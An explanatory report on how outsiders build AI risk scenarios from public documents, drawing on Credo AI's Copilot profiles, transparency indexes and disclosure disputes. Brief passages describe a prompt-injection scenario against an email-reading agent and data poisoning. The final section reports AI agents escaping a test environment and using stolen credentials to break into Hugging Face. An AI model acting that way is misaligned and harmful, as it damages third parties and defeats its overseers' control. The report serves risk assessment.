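# Building risk scenarios for AI systems from public documentation

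## What is a risk scenario, and how can public documents yield one?

A risk scenario is a specific account of how a use of an AI system could lead to harm. The organisation that built the system can write one from its own test results, training records and usage logs. Most other people don't have these, so they infer what could go wrong from academic papers, product pages, third-party tests and what is known about similar systems.

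In the summer of 2023, a company thinking of buying Microsoft 365 Copilot had to rely on public documents to assess it. Microsoft had announced on 16 March that the product would put GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and connect it to the customer's own emails, documents and chats. Only a select group of customers, whom Microsoft did not name, could use it, and four months later Microsoft had published no meaningful update. Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, tried to assess the product in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2023), using the announcement, the demonstration videos, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Microsoft's pages about a related cloud service.

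GPT-4 sometimes invents things, and Copilot could read whatever the employee using it could read. Credo AI inferred from these two facts that staff might use false statements in their work, that a dishonest employee could have Copilot summarise large amounts of confidential material in order to steal it, and that private data might end up in documents sent to the wrong people. Microsoft had not disclosed how often Copilot was wrong, which languages it supported, which model transcribed meetings, or whether a hospital could give it patient records without breaking US health-privacy law. Each of these is an information gap, a fact that a risk scenario depends on but that is missing from public sources.

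Credo AI also wrote that nobody, including Microsoft, had formally evaluated Copilot itself. No outsider could have known that Microsoft hadn't. The documents supported only the weaker claim that Microsoft had published no evaluation, and it is easy to confuse the two claims in this kind of work.

### The parts of a scenario

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as a "logically ordered chain of events" that runs from a single hazard to a concrete harm. The paper starts from safety engineering, where Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 that a description of risk needs a scenario (what can happen), a likelihood and a consequence. A good scenario includes the starting hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard might stop the chain, and the final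 harm.

A risk scenario for a product on sale has seven parts to fill in. Here is one of the Copilot scenarios divided into those parts.

| Part | In the Copilot leak scenario | Public basis in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Microsoft 365 Copilot, as announced in March 2023 | Announcement; unclear whether its GPT-4 was the one OpenAI had evaluated |
| Use | Drafting a document from company files | Announcement and demonstration videos |
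| User | An employee with legitimate access to those files | Microsoft's description of its intended users |
| Failure or abuse | The draft contains sensitive text and the employee gets no warning | Inference; no document settled whether Copilot gave warnings |
| Path to harm | The employee does not notice and shares the draft too widely | Inference from how people work |
| People affected | Whoever the data concerns, and the company | Depends on the buyer's files |
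| Mitigation (a measure meant to make the harm less likely or less severe) | Copilot retrieves only what the employee may already see | Microsoft's own statement, with no published test |

The analyst adds the step in which an employee forwards the wrong draft, which Microsoft did not describe. Adding it exposes the limits of the mitigation. Microsoft's permission controls can stop Copilot from fetching files the employee isn't allowed to open, but they don't stop an employee from properly fetching a file and then sending the result to the wrong person.

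*RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020), an earlier guide to writing such scenarios, sorts the causes of harm into three layers: the AI system, the organisation that provides the service, and the user. In the Copilot leak, the user takes the decisive step. This helps the buyer, who knows little about GPT-4's training but a good deal about how its own staff use email. The paper suggests that service providers read published guidelines, look up past incidents, and then have people from technology, legal affairs and sales discuss what could happen. An outsider can do the first two equally well.

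A risk category is much coarser than a scenario. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks by cause and by kind of harm. The Copilot leak would fall under its heading for systems that compromise privacy by obtaining, leaking or inferring sensitive information, but so would some failure of nearly every other product that handles text. A buyer cannot do much with the heading alone, but can check the specific steps in a scenario. If Copilot does warn people about sensitive content, the buyer knows which step of the scenario is weaker. Category names also hide disagreements. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

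An incident, by contrast, has already happened. In January 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat turned out to be summarising emails in users' Sent and Draft folders that carried a "confidential" label, although customers had set policies to keep Copilot away from them. Microsoft blamed a code error, and in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* a spokesperson maintained that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. An entry in a public incident monitor, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), classifies the same event as unauthorised access and a violation of privacy rights. (The entry's text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.)

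This incident confirms only part of the 2023 scenario. The product and the kind of data are the same, and in both cases Copilot mishandles the sensitivity of what it reads. But the failure was in a filter for labelled emails, which Credo AI had not discussed, and Microsoft denies that the last step of the scenario, in which the wrong person reads the text, took place.

### Models, systems and the documents that describe them

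A model such as GPT-4 is the trained component, while a system such as Copilot is the product around a model, including the interface, connections to company data, safeguards and users. The EU's AI Act makes roughly the same distinction. Recital 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components that become AI systems only with further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which typically count as systems because they usually have some form of interface. The Act gives model providers and system providers different duties, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out.

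The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts a system to use. Copilot has two developers, OpenAI for the model and Microsoft for the system, and the deployer is the company that buys it. The distinction matters when building scenarios because nearly all the public evidence in 2023 concerned the model. For instance, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was about 70 to 81 per cent accurate on OpenAI's own factuality tests, depending on the subject, but those tests didn't measure how often Copilot would get a company's sales figures wrong.

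Credo AI most carefully separated a model's weakness from the damage the surrounding system would let it do when it discussed prompt injection, an attack in which someone words an instruction to make a model misbehave. GPT-4 was susceptible, so Copilot probably was too. But Copilot appeared to access data through Microsoft systems separate from the model, and a manipulated model was unlikely to produce credentials it did not have. Credo AI therefore called the size of the risk unclear.

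Developers publish model cards, which describe a model, its evaluations and its limits, and system cards, which do the same for a system. The names vary. For example, GitHub's *Application card* for the inline suggestions in GitHub Copilot, a product that helps programmers write code, is in effect a system card because it covers the tool's purposes, capabilities and limitations.

### The "AI Risk Profiles" proposal

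The Copilot assessment was one of five that Credo AI published as examples of a general method. Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) set out the method in *AI Risk Profiles* in September 2023 and published the final version in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024). They argued that model cards were written for fairly technical readers and suited single-purpose systems better than systems with many purposes, where unplanned uses are the main worry. They also argued that the long technical reports released with models like GPT-4 did little for non-technical readers, and that neither type of document had a standard list of risks.

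Their answer is the risk profile, a structured report that collects a system's risk scenarios, mitigations, evaluations and legal compliance. It opens with an executive summary and an introduction to the system, its intended uses and its developer's reputation. A table then marks which of nine risk categories apply and whether the developer has done anything about each. The scenarios follow, category by category, and after them the evaluations and a check against eight laws and standards, such as the EU's data protection regulation. The nine categories are:

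- abuse and misuse
- compliance
- environmental and societal impact
- explainability and transparency
- fairness and bias
- long-term and existential risk
- performance and robustness
- privacy
- security

These categories overlap. A credit model that discriminates belongs under fairness, compliance and societal impact, and Sherman and Eisenberg would rather list a scenario three times than miss it. Opacity fits less well as a category, because a system does not hurt anyone just by being impossible to explain. Opacity does make other failures harder to catch and the profile itself harder to write.

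The most influential rule is that scenarios must cover harm from any use of the system, including uses the developer never intended. This is why the Copilot profile includes the dishonest employee, and also a personnel officer who uses Copilot to write Excel formulas for screening job applicants and breaks anti-discrimination law. Product pages will rarely mention either. Since the possible uses are endless, the profiler has to limit the list. Sherman and Eisenberg kept scenarios that seemed plausible and relevant to their readers, and gave extra weight to those that had recently drawn public attention. That extra weight is questionable, because Touzet and colleagues warn that people overestimate heavily discussed risks relative to duller and more common ones, and favouring scenarios in the news builds this error into the profile.

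For evidence, the proposal names four kinds of source. Credo AI's *Github Copilot* (2023), another of the five profiles, drew on all of them:

- **Academic articles** on a system's design, training data and evaluations. OpenAI's paper on Codex, the model behind GitHub Copilot, reported that it solved 28.8 per cent of a set of 164 programming problems when it had one attempt at each.
- **Marketing materials.** GitHub described a filter that blocks email addresses in the tool's suggestions, conceded that a determined user could get round it, and gave no figures on how well it worked.
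- **Independent evaluations**, meaning tests by people who neither built the system nor answer to its developer. These include replication studies, which try to reproduce an earlier result, and use-case evaluations, which test a system in the setting where people will use it. One such test of GitHub Copilot found that its solutions were always right for some search algorithms and never right for some sorting ones.
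- **Evaluations of analogous systems**, which are different systems similar enough for the evidence to bear on the one in question. Nobody had published the energy used to train Codex, so Credo AI took the figure for a Meta model of similar size, about 59 megawatt-hours, and argued that it was a lower bound because Meta had trained later, on more efficient hardware.

Credo AI's *Our Methodology for Developing the Profiles* adds lawsuits and regulatory notices to the list. Where the company found no mention of a mitigation, it reported a potential "unmitigated risk". The word "potential" is needed because many developers are reluctant to disclose how they design and train their systems, so an unmentioned mitigation may still exist.

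The five profiles cover Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT programming interface, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney. Sherman and Eisenberg had no help from the developers. They saw this as partly an advantage, because an outsider can include facts that would embarrass the developer. In the first version, they also doubted that a developer could judge its own transparency impartially. However, the developer knows of scenarios and test results that an outsider does not.

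The method's weakest point is that finding scenarios depends on the expertise of whoever is looking. Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledge that this leaves "significant latitude for subjectivity" and advise having several people with different views of risk contribute. Their own results illustrate the problem. In Credo AI's *AI Vendor Risk Profiles* (2023), which displays the five profiles side by side, the GPT interface carries a warning for long-term and existential risk, but Microsoft 365 Copilot does not. Both use GPT-4, and Credo AI attributed Copilot's risks mainly to the model. The difference is defensible, since an office assistant gives a model less room to act than an open programming interface does. But the proposal sets no threshold for when the warning applies, so two careful profilers could easily disagree. It left risk scoring as work in progress.

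Both authors worked at Credo AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The company ends its methodology page by noting that a public profile lacks the buyer's own context and offering its platform to supply it. When it announced the profiles, it also invited developers to have their own made with its help. In September 2024 it launched a registry that gives its customers ready-made risk information about AI suppliers, as PYMNTS reported in *Credo AI Debuts Artificial Intelligence Vendor Registry*. So the company gains if buyers see gaps that they need software to manage, and it also has reason to stay on good terms with developers. Neither interest makes the profiles wrong. They cite their sources, and a reader can check most of the reasoning. The choice of which scenarios to include is harder to check, so a commercial interest could influence it unnoticed.

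### Who uses risk profiles

Sherman and Eisenberg wrote for corporate buyers and for regulators who know something about AI. A buyer can use a profile to decide what to ask the developer and what controls to add. The Copilot profile, for example, noted that customers apparently could not log what their employees typed into the tool, which would have made any internal policy hard to enforce. A regulator can use a profile to help decide which systems need a closer look. Researchers can use the information gaps as a list of things to test, and journalists can ask the company's press office about them.

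A profile of this kind differs from a safety case, the document in which a developer argues that its system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones and gathers evidence for each. Touzet and colleagues explain that the writers of a safety case look for the smallest body of evidence that makes the argument credible, rather than trying to map every route to harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who has argued that people set on proving a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it is not. Hardly any outsider could show, without internal records, that all the serious routes to harm are closed, but a product announcement may be enough to argue that one looks open.

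Developers also write scenarios, and they have their own test results to work from. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign its safety chapter to identify the severe risks of their most advanced models through inventories, expert consultation and scenario analysis, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

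## How much do AI developers disclose about their systems?

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, looked for 100 facts about each large AI developer's main model. The average developer disclosed about 41 of them. The AI Agent Index, by a separate team, studied AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It found no public information for more than half of its safety questions. The two indexes measure different things, and neither result shows whether an outsider can complete a particular risk scenario from public documentation.

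### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each developer it covers a score out of 100 for what the developer discloses about one flagship model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, on which companies build many different products. The research team, mainly from Stanford, has published three editions of the index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

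A company's score is the number of yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 34 indicators for what went into the model (training data, computing power, money), 30 for the model itself and its tests, and 36 for what happens after release. One indicator, for example, covers the mix of languages in the training text. Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements, which numbered 138 among 1,300 scores in 2025. Each company sees its draft scores and can contest them or supply more information. This raised the 2025 scores by almost 10 points on average.

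A company can score well without publishing the information needed to build a risk scenario. It earns as many points for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing a risk evaluation. Since 2025, it can also earn some points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the business that has it. The scorers judge whether an answer is specific enough, which does not establish that it is true.

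| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports and could add new facts | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies wrote 7 reports, researchers wrote 6 | 41 | 95 | 14 |

Scores in 2025 varied widely around the average. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. The developers of the best-known models scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. Without IBM, the average would be 36.

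Developers that release their model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone download and run it, score 50 on average, against 35 for the rest. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that whole lead, and the other three (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) average about 30. Outsiders can test a downloaded model as much as they like without learning what its developer trained it on.

### Why the three averages don't show a trend

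The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and later fell to 41, but most of the rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers used only what they could find in public. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, in which the companies could publish facts for the first time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies did this for 16.6 indicators each on average. This added 14.2 points to the average score, or about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. It is uncertain whether the remaining 7 points reflect an improvement, because the two editions covered different groups of companies, and a company can find its own documents more easily than a researcher can.

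The 16.6 figure shows scenario writers how often missing information is something the developer has but hasn't published. Writer, for instance, revealed that it trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the same model researchers had scored it on in 2023. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new facts made up about half the score. An analyst who profiled these companies a few months earlier would have recorded dozens of gaps that the companies could fill within weeks.

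Some of the new facts would not have changed a risk scenario. Several companies simply clarified that they hadn't used outside workers to label data, and OpenAI's only addition concerned detecting machine-written text. But the figure leaves out what companies were unwilling to reveal, and they evidently know much more than even the 2024 reports contained. In the 2025 edition, the entries for Anthropic describe the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33.

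For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, altered 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some of the altered indicators are stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Four companies entered the index for the first time, including the two that came last.

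Fewer companies co-operated, too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official summary, 30 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. The researchers wrote reports for six others themselves, with an AI agent's help in the search. Those six companies average 25 points, and the seven that wrote their own average 54. Part of the gap arises because a company can add unpublished facts to its own report, but companies that refuse to write reports may also be more secretive in general. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average and the others 3.5, which suggests both explanations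 are partly right.

Some of the decline is real, though, because a few companies stopped answering questions that had not changed. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. Neither disclosed the same information about its 2025 model. Meta initially disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but later gave the type and total hours without the number. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the 17-point fall in the average, but they can't show how large the overall decline was.

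The December 2025 edition was still the latest on the project's website in July 2026. It covers the models that companies regarded as their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so anyone assessing a newer model has to check each fact again. The 13 reports behind the scores, all published by Stanford CRFM (2025), are a good place to start because they set out what each company disclosed for each indicator.

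### The AI Agent Index

The Transparency Index mostly covers models, but a risk scenario is usually about a product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys products, specifically 30 widely used agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Twelve work through a chat window, as ChatGPT Agent does. Five operate a web browser or a device for the user. The other 13 are business platforms on which a company sets up its own agents, for instance to answer customers or update sales records.

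For each agent, the researchers tried to fill in 45 fields, including its price, its legal owner and how a user can stop it. They read documentation, websites and published papers and watched demonstrations, but ran no tests. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The developers then had four weeks to correct the drafts, but the team received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The results are therefore close to what a diligent outsider could find alone.

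The survey did not count a safety test of the underlying model as a test of the agent. If a company built an agent on GPT-4, for example, the survey did not record OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 in the agent's evaluation field. This is the right rule for risk scenarios, as the Copilot example showed.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps are concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56 per cent) are empty, compared with about 8 per cent in the other categories combined. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about third-party testing. Developers published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, often without safety results.

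The 56 per cent figure slightly overstates developers' secrecy. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), the announcement of the survey, lists the eight safety fields: guardrails, containment, the kinds of risk evaluated, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. An empty incident field may just mean that there are no publicly known incidents. An empty field for safety evaluations is more worrying, although it doesn't prove that the developer ran none.

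Small differences between types of agent are also unreliable. When the University of Cambridge announced the results in February 2026, it reported 198 empty fields and said browser agents had the most missing safety information, at 64 per cent, against 63 for business platforms. The paper's revised figures reverse that order, with 60 per cent for browser agents and 66 for business platforms. Chat agents clearly have the least missing information in both versions, at 43 and then 44 per cent.

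Staufer and colleagues give two different counts of agents with their own system cards. Their main findings list four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but a case study lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Four is probably the number of agents for which the developer has published any agent-specific safety evaluation, and two the number with a separate card. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* fits this reading, since it describes the same four as the only ones among 13 highly autonomous agents with any such evaluation. The entry for Claude Code also suggests it, because the safety evidence listed there is a section on misuse of agents in the system card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. An analyst looking for evidence about Claude Code would therefore have to read the model's system card.

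The two indexes can give quite different impressions of the same company, so a developer's general reputation for openness is a poor guide to what it has published about a particular product. IBM came first in the Transparency Index, but its agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate, is one of four products in the Agent Index that can act on their own but have no documented way to stop them. Anthropic scored 46 in the Transparency Index, but its Claude Code is the only agent in the Agent Index with information in all eight safety fields.

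Many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, are in neither index. Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 Transparency Index, and Microsoft's entry in the Agent Index is Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. GitHub Copilot is also missing, because the Agent Index excludes tools that only write code.

### What each gap does to a scenario

A gap in disclosure matters most when a step in a scenario depends on the missing fact. Without information about training data, for example, it is hard to establish how a privacy or bias scenario begins. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed none of five basic facts about their training data, such as its size and its mix of languages.

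Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain whether or how a deletion request affects training data. Suppose a woman discusses her divorce with a chatbot and later asks the company to delete the conversation, but a newer model repeats the details to a stranger. This can happen only if the company trained the newer model on her conversation and her request did not remove it from the training data. An analyst can conclude from these policies that the leak is possible, but not whether the woman's request would have prevented it.

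The same difficulty arises with bias scenarios. If a city council wants a chatbot to answer residents in Somali, the amount of Somali text in the training data would be an early sign of how well it will serve them. Without that figure, the council has to test the chatbot's answers. A test may well show that the answers are worse in Somali, but it won't show whether a shortage of data is the cause, so the council can't judge which other languages are likely to have the same problem.

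Usage data determines how many people a failure could reach. A rough estimate of the harm is a product of three numbers:

harms per day = uses per day × share of uses that go wrong × share of those failures that hurt someone

Suppose testers find dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 answers about medicines, and one in ten people who receive it act on it and are injured. At a million such questions a day, the estimate is ten injuries a day. At 10,000 questions a day, it is one injury every ten days. The test results are the same in both cases, so only the developer's usage figures could show which estimate is closer.

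No company in the Transparency Index published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic has gone furthest, with an analysis of a million consumer conversations that helps show what people use Claude for. IBM and Writer replied that they lack much of this information because their customers run the models and don't report back. Nobody may know the total for such models, and asking the developer to disclose more won't reveal it. A single deployer can still estimate exposure among the people it serves. A hospital, for example, can do this for its own patients if it knows how many questions its staff ask.

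When a developer doesn't disclose its evaluation methods, outsiders can't check its reassuring claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only IBM also released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests, so a model may have done well partly because it had seen the answers.

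The Breeze agents from HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, went through a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. In one possible scenario, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and a Breeze agent that reads the email sends back customer records. A buyer can't tell whether the specialists tried this attack or tested only the login page and the servers, so the test gives no good reason to drop the scenario or treat it as less likely.

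Other gaps affect later steps, or how far old evidence still applies:

| Missing fact | How common the gap is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How well the developer's mitigations work | 10 of 13 companies (Wan and colleagues) | Whether a safeguard would stop the chain of events or only slow it down |
| How the developer numbers and retires versions of a model | At least 6 of 13 companies (Wan and colleagues) | Whether last year's test was of the model now on sale |
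| Environmental impact of training | 10 of 13 companies (Wan and colleagues) | The size of any environmental harm, unless the analyst borrows a figure from another model, as Credo AI did for Codex |
| How to stop an agent that is already running | 4 of 30 agents (Staufer and colleagues) | Whether a user who notices a mistake can limit the damage |
| Whether an agent tells people by default that it is an AI | 21 of 30 agents (Staufer and colleagues) | Whether the person at the other end knows to be careful |

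Developers publish a lot about their mitigations but little evidence that they work. Eight of the 13 companies listed the mitigations they had built into their models, and five explained which risk each one addressed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any test of whether the mitigations worked, and no company published a test that an outsider could repeat. An analyst using most developers' documents can therefore name a mitigation but has no evidence of how often it fails.

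## Why do developers withhold information, and what can the law make them publish?

Developers usually say that disclosure would help competitors or people who want to misuse a model. They probably also want to avoid copyright lawsuits and the cost of documentation, though they have less reason to say so publicly. The reason affects whether anyone can get the missing information, because a developer may show a trade secret to a buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement but can't share facts it never recorded.

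The best-known refusal to publish details about a model came with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of exams and describes its risks at length, from bias to cyberattacks. It leaves out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used in training, the training method, and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

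Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the company kept details of GPT-4 secret mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe…'*). He said safety would become a reason to limit such information later, once models were capable enough to be very harmful.

### Competition

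xAI, which makes the Grok models, has argued in court that disclosing details of its training data would help its competitors. It sued to block AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, as trade secrets. It argues that competitors who learned which sources they were missing would immediately get them. In its example, many developers might train on court websites, but one that also uses a less obvious site, or collects lawyers' briefs, could end up with a better legal model. xAI also argues that consumers care about how a model performs and have little use for technical details of its data.

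The argument is much stronger for specific methods than for general facts. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary on the case, Hattingh (2026) imagines that xAI has found an unusually good rule for filtering data. The company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Hattingh accepts that xAI probably has some valuable secrets, and that outsiders can't easily judge the worth of information they haven't seen. But a high-level summary probably wouldn't expose those secrets.

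Hattingh also disputes the claim that only rivals would benefit. Researchers could use a list of data sources to judge whether test questions were in a model's training data and how exposed the model is to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training material to make the model misbehave. Both facts matter to a risk scenario, even if few consumers would look them up.

Direct rivals keep different facts secret, whereas they should keep roughly the same ones secret if competition forced them to. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers, and Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did in the 2025 Transparency Index. The two exceptions were rewards for reporting bugs and the policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, so Anthropic disclosed 13 things that OpenAI did not. Publishing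 them can't have been ruinous, because Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much priority a company gives it, and that no industry-wide pressure explains the differences.

Still, a developer's electricity use can reveal how much computation it used. In 2024 AI21 Labs published both figures for training its model: 6 × 10²³ operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. A rival with similar chips could use this ratio to estimate another company's computation from its electricity figure. A developer that wants to hide its computation therefore has some reason to hide its energy use and carbon footprint too. OpenAI withheld all three for GPT-4. AI21 Labs published none of these figures for its 2025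 model.

The court has not settled whether xAI's secrets are at risk. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, and criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A company must show more than a possibility to have a law suspended.

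### Misuse and security

Some information does help attackers, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a description of the phrases a filter misses. Until the developer fixes the weakness, either one is close to a set of instructions. The number of chips used in training is of little use to someone who wants to misuse a finished model. It could help someone build a similar model from scratch, which is the danger Sutskever had in mind, but building one takes the resources of a large company or a government.

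OpenAI's 2023 report applies the safety argument to architecture, hardware and data all at once, without explaining which of them would be dangerous to reveal. Sherman and Eisenberg go too far the other way when they describe developers as withholding information "under pretenses of competition or potential for misuse". The word "pretenses" assumes that the reasons are insincere. It is better to ask who could use each fact, and whether another developer has already published it:

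| Withheld fact | Use to a rival | Use to an attacker | Who has published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Some; it indicates the rival's budget and methods | Little | AI21 Labs and Writer, in 2024 |
| Detailed list of data sources | Considerable | Some; it shows where to plant poisoned text | Most developers give only broad groups |
| Prompts used in risk tests | Little | Considerable, if the prompts still work | IBM |
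| Results of tests of mitigations | Little | Little | Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI |
| How to stop a running agent | None | Almost none | Developers of most agents in the AI Agent Index |

A developer can often publish a test's results without revealing the method of attack. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get a medical chatbot to describe a lethal dose, and its filter blocks 970 attempts. A hospital can infer from the 3 per cent failure rate that the filter will slow a determined person down but probably won't stop them. An attacker learns only that it may be worth trying again. If the developer also published the 30 successful prompts, the hospital would learn a little more and the attacker a great deal more. The developer therefore has good reason to redact the prompts but little reason to redact the failure rate.

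Deciding whether to publish data sources is harder, because a list that helps a researcher look for poisoned text also helps an attacker decide where to put it. A developer could reasonably name its large sources but not small ones that a single person could alter.

### Copyright

Companies rarely say they withhold information to avoid being sued, so the evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The sums at stake are large enough to influence them. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A precise list of training data would help authors and artists decide whether they have a claim, but it would also help competitors. A company that withholds the list to protect a trade secret therefore also makes itself harder to sue, and an outsider can't tell which benefit it values more.

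Someone who sues a developer may still get access to training data that the developer keeps secret. According to xAI's motion, courts have issued protective orders to keep AI training data confidential during litigation, including in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Under these orders, lawyers and experts may examine material that the public never sees. An analyst can sometimes learn from the public parts of a lawsuit that a developer used a particular collection of books, but they shouldn't expect to see the whole dataset.

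### The cost of documentation

Some organisations lack the expertise or staff to document their AI systems. The CDT (2024), a civil liberties organisation, told the US standards agency NIST that only 19 per cent of organisations in a KPMG survey felt they had enough expertise for robust AI risk management. It added that young companies are even less likely to have staff for this. Because the survey covered organisations in general, it is better evidence about a small supplier of hiring software than about OpenAI or Google.

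Large developers complain of the burden too. In its motion, xAI objected that AB 2013 would require it to find, collect and summarise information about the datasets behind every model it had released. But xAI also said it restricts access to each dataset to the employees who need it, with time limits and security alerts. A company with such controls should have at least a basic record of what data it holds.

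AI21 Labs and Writer are far smaller than Google and Meta but scored well above them in the Transparency Index, so cost doesn't explain the pattern of disclosure among large developers. Companies that wrote their own reports scored higher, which suggests that effort makes a difference. Some gaps probably exist because nobody at the company took the time to answer.

The CDT regards documentation as a precondition for managing risk, since a company can't sort its uses of AI into safer and riskier ones if it hasn't kept track of them. If a supplier answers a buyer's question with "we don't have that information", that may therefore be a warning sign that it hasn't assessed the risk either. A supplier that answers "we can't publish that" may still have assessed the risk internally.

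### Confidential disclosure, and the dismissals at OpenAI

A regulator or independent evaluator can check information that would be unsafe or costly to publish. OpenAI promised in its GPT-4 report to give further technical details to third parties who could advise on how to weigh secrecy against the scientific value of openness. Hattingh, who generally favours disclosure, accepts that giving information to regulators might satisfy part of the public's interest in it. The public then has to rely on the evaluator's judgment, but may get a conclusion based on records outsiders could not otherwise have seen.

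OpenAI made such an arrangement in 2026. In July it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Outsiders learned more from the report than they could have worked out from OpenAI's product pages.

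In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over how its staff had dealt with outsiders. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail of what the three had done.

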